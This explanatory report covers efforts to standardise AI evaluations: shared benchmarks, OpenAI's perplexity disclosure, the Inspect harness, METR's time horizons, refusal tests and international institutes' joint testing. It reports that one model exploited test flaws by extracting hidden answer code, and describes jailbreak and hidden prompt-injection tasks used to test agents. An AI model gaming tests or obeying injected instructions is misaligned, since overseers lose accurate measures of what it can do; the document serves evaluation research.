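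Whether a cautious model or a bolder one scores higher depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the cautious model declines 70 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while the bolder one declines 10 and gets 40 right and 50 wrong. If only correct answers count, the bolder model wins by 40 to 15. If each mistake also loses a point, the cautious model wins by 0 to −10. These figures are invented, but any two companies comparing their models would have to agree on whether to penalize mistakes.

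The exercise produced some credible evidence, since each company published results in which its rival's models beat its own. But it didn't produce a shared protocol, because each company agreed only to let a competitor test its models, and each used the tests it already had. OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models far better than the other's. The results also became outdated quickly, since both companies had released newer models by the time the results were published.

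Both companies called the exercise a pilot. In September 2026, more than a year later, Elon Musk called for rival developers to test each other's models, which suggests the practice had not become routine. OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile given independent evaluators more access. These evaluators can test both companies' models without working for a competitor.

### No common list of benchmarks

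When a developer releases a model, it chooses which test results to publish. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mainly tested their models against different benchmarks for responsible AI. This makes it hard for customers and regulators to compare the models. It also allows selective reporting. If two models each win five of ten tests, each developer can publish only the five its own model won.

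Evidence on biological risk is especially hard to compare across companies because much of it comes from tests that only one company can run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic combined trials with beginners, tasks in which the model tried to automate acquiring a pathogen, and the public benchmark LAB-Bench. A rival could run LAB-Bench on its own model, but it would have to reconstruct the other tests from a description, and publishing a complete description might not be safe.

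Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and OpenAI has used it as one piece of evidence on whether a model could automate AI research. For some time OpenAI reported results on the 477 problems it could run reliably on its own systems, while Anthropic reported results for the Claude 4 models on all 500. A model that solves 358 of the 477 scores 75%. Its score on the full set could range from 71.6%, if it fails the other 23 problems, to 76.2%, if it solves them. That range is wide enough to change the order of the leading models when they are a point or two apart.

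### OpenAI proposes a common measure

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. They also agreed to establish standards and best practices, but left open how they would do so.

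OpenAI moved first on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores that AI companies normally keep secret. He argued that developers should use the same measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. This is the market-leadership route to a standard, in which one firm commits and hopes the others will follow.

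The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Before a developer trains a model to be a useful assistant, it trains it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. To calculate perplexity, an evaluator takes text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

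loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better.

OpenAI published scores for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders could not see this part of OpenAI's progress as directly from the usual benchmarks, so the disclosure was valuable even if no one adopts the measure.

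A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested a use for the measure in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set that threshold, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

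Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, replied on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures. But Anthropic did not accept the rule that OpenAI wanted to build on its disclosure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

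One difficulty with limiting loss is that it measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, to teach it to write code, solve problems and behave well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own scores for loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A developer that had reached a limit on loss could therefore carry on improving its models through reinforcement learning.

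The scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own private code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors. Anthropic used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes their scores even when they predict the text equally well. For example, if the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,000 for two models on the same document, a model that divides it into 500 tokens has a loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of about 7.4, while one that divides it into 400 tokens has a loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.2.

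Dividing by the number of characters would solve the token problem. Choosing the text is harder, because a fair comparison needs text that no company has trained on, and someone trustworthy would have to keep it secret from all of them. Someone would also have to test each company's model as it stood after pretraining, a version developers rarely let outsiders use.

Developers would still find it easier to agree on a measure than on a limit. If everyone reports perplexity on the same text, a developer has little to gain from reporting something else. But each developer has a reason to break a limit, because a company that goes past it while the others wait gets a more powerful model and a head start. OpenAI argues for shared rules for this reason, and says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In the two-developer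 game, a common test could hold without enforcement, but a common limit probably couldn't. Developers who try to negotiate a limit among themselves may also face antitrust problems.

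## Why did some tools and measures become the default?

Developers report different benchmarks, but outside evaluators have started to use the same software. METR and Apollo Research both built their own harnesses, then moved to Inspect, a free harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). People who argue about the speed of AI progress also tend to cite the same measure, METR's time horizon. No test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests has become the default, even though researchers released two good ones for free in 2024.

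### A harness made of interchangeable parts

An evaluator builds a test in Inspect from separate parts. The dataset is a table in which each row has an input for the model and a target, which is either the correct answer or guidance for grading. The solver determines how the model gets from the input to the final answer. It might pass the input straight to the model, or have the model reason first, criticise its own draft or work as an agent with tools. The scorer can compare text or use a language model to grade the answer. If the model has to run code, it does so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the evaluator's machine. Inspect records each run in a log that other people can open and check.

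The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* includes an example test based on stories in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects. One story ends with the question of where Hannah will look for a sweater, and the target answer is "pantry". The solver has the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its answer. A language model scores the result. An evaluator can run the same test on another company's model by changing one name in a command.

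The evaluator could also delete the self-criticism step, which might change the score. Inspect standardises how people write and record a test, but they decide what the test contains.

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024. Later that year it launched Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests, with the non-profits Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire explains in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, so work was duplicated and nobody outside each organisation checked its code. The library began with dozens of tests, including agent benchmarks that had been slow to set up, and later grew to more than 200.

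In June 2026, UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which covers the systems an organisation needs around a harness. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes five layers: writing the tests, isolating them safely, connecting to model providers, giving researchers a place to work, and running very large open models. A new institute could copy all five layers or just one.

### Who uses Inspect?

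The best evidence of adoption comes from organisations that abandoned their own tools. Apollo Research announced its switch in November 2024, after a three-month trial. It had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own harness, so it chose with experience of a working alternative.

METR's switch is more surprising because its own open-source harness, Vivaria, had features that Inspect lacked. According to METR's *Comparison with Inspect*, last updated in August 2024, Vivaria could limit the tokens, time and money an agent used, and it let a person approve each action or return to an earlier point in a run and try again. Inspect had standard log files that users could share with anyone, and it handled simple question-and-answer tests as well as agents. METR's *Vivaria* page now recommends Inspect for new projects, and METR has built *Hawk*, a platform for running Inspect tests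 at scale on cloud computers.

The evidence that governments have adopted Inspect is weaker. UK AISI uses it for many of its own tests and says other government institutions have adopted it, but doesn't name them. In a funding request on Manifund, the maintainers of Inspect Evals list the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the library's users, though they had a reason to mention prominent users there.

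Allaire wrote in 2024 that leading AI companies were among more than 50 contributors to Inspect. That shows interest, but a company's engineers can contribute code without the company using Inspect to decide whether a model is safe to release. So while Inspect is clearly a default for some leading independent evaluators, it is less clear that it is one for the companies they evaluate.

Other harnesses do somewhat different jobs. Researchers mostly use lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, to run established academic benchmarks on models they can download. Stanford's HELM compares many models on a wide range of tasks and reports qualities such as fairness alongside accuracy. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, is for companies testing applications built on a language model. Inspect can do some of this work too, but it is especially suited to testing agents,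 which is what Apollo and METR needed help with.

### Measuring a model in human working time

METR's time horizon spread differently, because hardly anyone besides METR calculates it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took three people one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. The model then attempts each task six times with a scaffold, and software checks whether it succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that people also review runs in which the model may have cheated.

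METR then fits a curve to the results. In its original method, the chance p that a model completes a task of human length t is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where α reflects the model's ability and β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero and the time horizon is 2 to the power of α/β. Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with t in minutes. The 50% horizon is then 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would have an 80% horizon of only 26 minutes and would complete about 24% of eight-hour tasks.

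A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, and agents usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

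### Why so many people cite one evaluator's chart

Industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts widely cite METR's chart of time horizons, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Even in *Against the METR graph*, the AI publication Transformer acknowledges that it regularly cites the chart. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI risks.

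The time-horizon chart likely became a default partly because it measures AI progress by how long tasks take people. A reader who knows nothing about AI can see that going from four-minute tasks to two-hour tasks is a big improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a rival measure, combines many benchmarks but has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the link to human time as the chart's key idea.

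The unit also lets METR replace old tasks without starting a new scale. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. A saturated benchmark barely separates the best models because their scores are so close. Percentage scores on its replacement aren't directly comparable with the old ones because the questions are different. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it could still report the results in hours and plot them on the same chart as results for models from 2019.

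The chart was also easy to adopt because nobody had to change how they worked. METR can test a public model without waiting for its developer to accept a common protocol, and a journalist can cite the result without running any tests.

Developers have since borrowed the idea of sorting tasks by how long they would take a person, but they use their own tasks. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents complete 46% of them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, calculated from companies' internal data.

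In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that extrapolating from METR's results gives time horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam used the Epoch index to extrapolate because METR hadn't measured the models in question. Employees' tasks also depend on knowledge of their company's projects, which METR deliberately leaves out of its own tasks. The comparison therefore shows how little two "time horizons" may have in common when they are based on different tasks, not that METR measured its tasks badly.

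### Where the time horizon stops working

METR can measure a model's horizon only if some tasks are too hard for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, and Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Technical choices also affect estimates more in this range. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

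The scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look the same on the chart.

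Human times are uncertain as well. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement from timed attempts and used an expert's value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for this and for people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the chart is better evidence for the trend than for any one model's score.

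Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) assesses public models on skills relevant to AI research. Faisal reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, which would be roughly a tenfold increase each year. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would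 be extremely expensive.

METR also added tasks that software can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to show a trend, so METR's well-known time horizon chart still mainly describes work that a computer can check.

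### Refusal tests never settled on one procedure

HarmBench and StrongREJECT looked like good candidates for a common test of safeguards. HarmBench provides a set of harmful requests, a way to compare attack methods, and a trained model that determines whether an attack succeeded. StrongREJECT provides forbidden questions and a grader that accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is, because a model that stops refusing may still produce useless advice.

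Ulurmak and Kurban credit both with standardising important parts of safety testing. But when they examined public evidence on ten leading models, they found no broad protocol that organisations applied consistently. Organisations used different threat models, numbers of attempts, graders and ways of reporting results. A single protocol covering several kinds of safety is a demanding standard, and public documents can't rule out private agreements, but these differences prevent direct comparison of the published refusal scores.

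The number of attempts alone can determine whether a model looks safe. If an attack has a 2% chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. The choice of grader also affects the result. Suppose a model complies with 30 out of 100 dangerous requests, but 12 of its answers are too vague to help anyone. The attack's measured success rate would be 30% if the grader counted every answer that isn't a refusal, but 18% if it counted only useful ones.

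The threat model describes who the attacker is and what they can do. A company that offers a chatbot might assume that attackers can only type messages and will lose their accounts if they keep trying. A developer that lets people download its model has to assume attackers can retrain it to stop refusing. If both companies had to use the same test, their results would be comparable, but at least one result would measure resistance to an attack that the developer has little reason to worry about.

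### What the successful cases had in common

| Possible cause | Inspect | METR's time horizon | HarmBench and StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free code | Yes | Analysis code and data, but some tasks are private | Yes |
| Credible sponsor | Government institute | Independent non-profit | Academic and non-profit researchers |
| Saves work | Yes, for anyone building tests | Yes, because METR runs the test | Yes, but users still have to choose attacks |
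| Comparable with past results | No past results at launch | Yes, back to 2019 | Only if the settings match |
| Easy to extend | Yes | METR can add longer tasks | Yes, but new attacks change the test |
| Result judges the adopter | No | Not usually | Yes, when a developer adopts it |

Charging for Inspect would probably have slowed its spread, but being free isn't enough to make a tool the default. The refusal tests were also free, and so was Vivaria, which METR is winding down.

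Each project also had a respectable sponsor. UK AISI's service impressed Apollo Research. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* says the developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many requested features by the next morning. Apollo also expected them to maintain the software for at least a few years. The maintainers of Inspect Evals say that people would otherwise have to rely on unmaintained research code, so reliable upkeep may be a large part of what a government sponsor adds. It mattered to Apollo, an important user, and plausibly to others.

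The evidence is strongest that organisations adopted shared tools to save work. Apollo expected to spend weeks converting its existing tests to Inspect, but it also expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build. It had found it painful to rewrite tests for partners who used different software, and it would have to do less of this as more partners adopted Inspect. Arthur's adoption model is based on this kind of increasing return. Apollo called Inspect a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. Its announcement also urged other organisations to join, so it had a reason to emphasise the benefits. But its explanation is fairly convincing because it had just given up a working tool of its own.

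Comparability with past results probably helped the time horizon catch on a lot, since a trend is hard to see without a long series. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from how people use the chart and not from their stated reasons for choosing it. Comparability can't explain Inspect's early success, because there were no past Inspect results to compare with.

Ease of extension helped Inspect because organisations could adopt it without changing what they tested. Apollo gave up some control over the software's design but kept its own tests. METR kept its own tasks and built Hawk on top of Inspect. A common refusal protocol would require much more, because an organisation would have to accept someone else's attacks, limits and grader. Any group that added a new attack or allowed more attempts would create another variant. Ease of extension plausibly explains all three cases, but three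 cases are too few to separate its effect from those of the other differences between them.

The last possibility is that companies resist measures that might embarrass them. Apollo and METR could adopt Inspect without being evaluated with it, and METR didn't need developers to endorse its chart. A developer that committed to a common refusal test could no longer choose the number of attempts and the grader used for its published score. Developers therefore have a motive to avoid committing, but this is only weak evidence of why they acted as they did.

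Academic researchers have no chatbot to protect, yet their refusal tests also differ. Ulurmak and Kurban declined to combine results across the studies they surveyed, partly because the threat models and graders varied so much. Some of that variety is useful because attackers keep inventing methods, so a fixed set of attacks soon becomes outdated. Developers' interests may help explain why company reports are hard to compare, but refusal tests would probably have differed anyway.

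## What happens when independent institutes run the same test?

Government AI institutes have no product of their own to protect, and since 2024 they have worked to make their test results consistent. In three joint exercises, they learned that two competent teams can easily get different scores from the same model and questions. Some differences came from mistakes they could fix, and others from legitimate choices about what to measure.

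### A network without power over its members

The institutes work together through a group that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. By February 2026 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* links the new name to a narrower focus on the science of testing.

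The Network can't make an institute adopt a test or even take part in an exercise, so the UK, which coordinates it in 2026, has to rely on persuasion. Participants from every member except the US are listed for the second and third exercises. Members also have their own aims. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US agency NIST says that its AI centre takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation and "reflect American values", and that it will keep advocating for US interests.

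### A maths test with a bug

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began with a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested it in October and November 2024. They used public benchmarks that were probably saturated, because they wanted to study joint testing rather than learn anything new about the model. Their experts met every week, wrote down their settings, and used two harnesses, Inspect and Moonshot. These were very good conditions for getting the same result.

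One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples, but the US institute reported a score of 96.4%, and Singapore's first score was 89.9%.

The institutes shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two hidden dependencies: how the software extracted the final answer from the model's reply, and how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. Either can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. If the limit cuts off a correct solution just before its last line, the software finds no answer. If the software takes the last number in the reply, it reads "She has 42 apples left after 3 days" as 3. After the institutes fixed these problems, Singapore's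 score rose to 96.2%.

After the correction, the model's error rate on GSM8K fell from 10.1% to 3.8%. About 62% of the mistakes in Singapore's first result therefore came from the test set-up, or about 83 answers out of 1,319.

A score of 89.9% doesn't look suspicious on its own, so Singapore might never have found the problem without the other institutes' results. But comparing scores only reveals mistakes that the teams don't share. If all three had used the same faulty parser, they would have agreed on the wrong number. Teams are also likely to look hardest for bugs behind the score that stands out, so agreement after debugging is weaker evidence than agreement on the first attempt.

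Some disagreement remained after the repairs. The UK's score was 94.8%, give or take 0.6 points, which is 1.6 points below the US score. Different worked examples may explain part of the gap.

### A reading test with three right answers

The institutes also used SQuAD 2.0, which gives the model a passage and asks questions about it. Some of the questions can't be answered from the passage, so the test also measures how readily a model makes things up. This time the institutes wrote different prompts to see how much the score would change.

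| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| **Singapore** | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| **US** | 0 | Yes | Detailed, after extra work to improve the score | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines precision, P, with recall, R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On SQuAD, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model included. If the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and the model replies "It was Marie Curie", two of its four words match, so precision is 0.5. Recall is 1 because the model included both reference words. The F1 score is therefore about 0.67, although the model identified the right person. An instruction to reply with only the name would raise the score to 1 without improving the model's reading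 ability.

Debugging could not have closed the 9.4-point gap between the UK and US scores, because the UK's score estimates how well the model does with a simple request, while the US score estimates how well it does after someone has worked on the prompt. Both estimates are useful, unlike the Llama maths score produced when the software misread the model's answers.

To tell an error from a choice, a team can ask whether it would correct its score after reading the model's answers, even if the purpose of the test stayed the same. Singapore corrected its GSM8K score after reading the answers, while the UK had no reason to correct its SQuAD score. The same setting can be an error or a choice, depending on the test's purpose. A tight token limit is a mistake in a test of the most a model can do, but a reasonable choice in a test of what it can do with little compute.

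For SQuAD, the institutes recommended reporting the spread of scores across different prompts. A reader learns more from knowing that the model scored between 73 and 83 than from seeing only the 83. The institutes also discussed writing down their methods before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results.

### One grader in ten languages

The US institute ran a third benchmark in the pilot, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given it worked examples in English for every language, which may have contributed to the gap. The Network had many native speakers who could have written better examples.

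In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). They drew on about 700 English prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's protections), and translated more than 6,000 prompts.

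Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes that knew each language checked the model's answers. The exercise therefore provides better evidence about grading than about whether separate teams get the same score. (Australia and Japan did repeat the tests in Mandarin and Japanese, with slightly different computing set-ups.)

Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models were usually a little less safe in other languages than in English, and they were worst at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

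A third language model graded the same answers. How often it disagreed with the human reviewers depended heavily on the language:

| Language | Answers on which the AI grader and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| The other four | 5% or less |

Most often, the model had given a warning but helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what condition the hair needed to be in. The AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

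Using the same grader everywhere doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts in each of two languages. If the grader misses a tenth of the unsafe answers in one language and three quarters in the other, the model will appear unsafe 18% of the time in the first and 5% in the second.

The human reviewers' grades were an imperfect standard too. Some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had only a few reviewers. The right grade also sometimes depended on where the reviewer lived. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, noted that some prompts about copyright no longer tested anything harmful under Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, for example, came out of copyright there in 2016. A reviewer in a country where it was still protected could have correctly given the same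 answer a different grade.

Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, trying several AI graders and sets of grading instructions, and having more people check one another's work. They also recommend repeated runs, because their main results came from a single run in each language.

### Agents that fail safely and unsafely

The third exercise tested agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

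Singapore ran 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in each of nine languages, with Hindi replacing Cantonese and Malay. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as sending information to a contact when two contacts had the same name.

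| | Average | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks passed by Model A (larger, closed)** | 46% | 33–57% |
| **Tasks passed by Model B (smaller, open)** | 23% | 14–35% |
| **Disagreement between people and AI grader C** | 23% | 15–36% |
| **Disagreement between people and AI grader D** | 28% | 23–41% |

An agent could fail a task by doing something dangerous, by refusing a harmless request, or by not managing to use its tools, so Model A's 54% failure rate doesn't measure only dangerous behavior. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't use its tools.

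Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canada's institute found that both models handled harmless requests better in Farsi than in English, including when the requests came with hidden malicious instructions. It suspected that the models were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate was extremely hard to interpret and that evaluators should report each type of task separately.

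The AI graders were less reliable here than in the multilingual exercise. If an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for partly complying, but some AI graders passed it. Such disagreements distort the pass rate more when they go mostly in one direction. Suppose people pass 46% of an agent's runs and an AI grader disagrees with them on 23% of all runs. The grader will report a pass rate of 69% if every disagreement is a run it wrongly passed. If the disagreements go equally in both directions, it will report 46%, matching people's rate despite the errors. In most languages the AI graders were too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people.

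Some of this was the evaluators' fault. Their original grading instructions listed only ways to fail, so the evaluators had to rewrite them to define success as well. France's institute also noticed that the AI graders had to identify the type of each task, which the evaluators already knew, so it wrote and tested simpler instructions.

The results for individual languages are weak evidence, because each task ran only once and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. The evidence that the AI graders are unreliable is stronger, since both disagreed with people on at least 15% of tasks in every language.

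### Changing one setting at a time

In the cyberattack part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models, E and F, hacking puzzles from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. The institutes agreed on a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a common set of tools. (Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are.) Each institute then changed one setting while keeping the others fixed.

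Most changes had surprisingly little effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and more elaborate prompts didn't help. When the institutes took away the tool for running Python code, the agents often found another way to run it from the command line. Their success rates fell only slightly, but on Intercode, Model E's token use rose 13-fold and Model F's rose 120-fold.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles but 10.5% of the Cybench puzzles. Reporting just one of these numbers as the model's hacking ability would be very misleading.

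Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 also reduced Model E's average score on Intercode by 39%, but hardly changed Model F's. (The summary by Seah and colleagues attributes the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats this, but the detailed results point to Model E.) The difference probably came from another hidden dependency, the limits on which tokens each model could choose. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens at each step, and only from those that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had neither restriction, so the same temperature allowed it much more randomness.

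These results seem to conflict with the pilot, in which small differences in method changed scores considerably. One reason may be that the institutes in the pilot had set up their tests separately, while those in the cyberattack exercise started from a common baseline and so had fewer chances to differ by accident. That would be a strong argument for sharing procedures, but the evidence is weak because Seah and colleagues tested only two models and two alternative prompts, and their margins of error were wide.

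Institutes that share a test also share its faults. One Intercode puzzle told the agent to open a file called encrypt.txt that was actually named encrypt.py, and this mistake caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Institutes using the same copy would all have underestimated the agent, and comparing their scores would not have revealed the problem. A search for error messages found signs of technical problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's, although a more capable agent might have worked around many of these problems.

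### How the lessons became written guidance

In December 2025, Network members met researchers and companies in San Diego to work out what they agreed on. They published eight areas of consensus in February 2026. Several address problems from the exercises: evaluators should read transcripts to check their results, report how they elicited a model's performance, and consider different languages and cultures. The others, such as having a clear objective and making the main findings easy to understand, are similarly broad.

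The members also published a list of questions they hadn't settled. They didn't agree on how flexible a report template should be, what evaluators should do first when money is short, or how much to reveal about their methods. They also left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. They did agree on principles, and NIST called that agreement "preliminary consensus".

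NIST had published its draft guidance, AI 800-2, two weeks earlier, on 30 January. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them automatically, and analyse and report the results. NIST invited comments until the end of March and asked, among other things, which of the practices were established and which were emerging. The Network was still linking to NIST's initial draft when it released its own guidance in July.

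The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its *Best Practice* document alongside a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document builds on NIST's draft but gives more specific advice to third-party evaluators. It is mainly for evaluators who run existing tests, and it gives them a good deal of freedom.

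| Part of the evaluation | What the guidance recommends | What the evaluator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Define what the test should measure before running it | The purpose and the benchmark |
| **Prompts and settings** | Record each change and its effect, and tune on separate questions | The prompt, the temperature, and whether to leave safeguards on |
| **Scoring** | Use the same criteria and graders throughout, and check AI graders against people | The criteria, the grader, and how to combine repeated attempts |
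| **Sample size** | Run several attempts and report the uncertainty | The number of questions and attempts |
| **Records** | Keep full logs, with the versions of the model and code | The harness |

Two evaluators could follow all of this advice and still run different tests, but their records should make it possible to work out why their scores differ. In the pilot, the institutes needed a joint investigation to do that. The guidance also recommends comparing a few results with published scores before a full run and investigating any large gap, a simple check that could have caught Singapore's bug.

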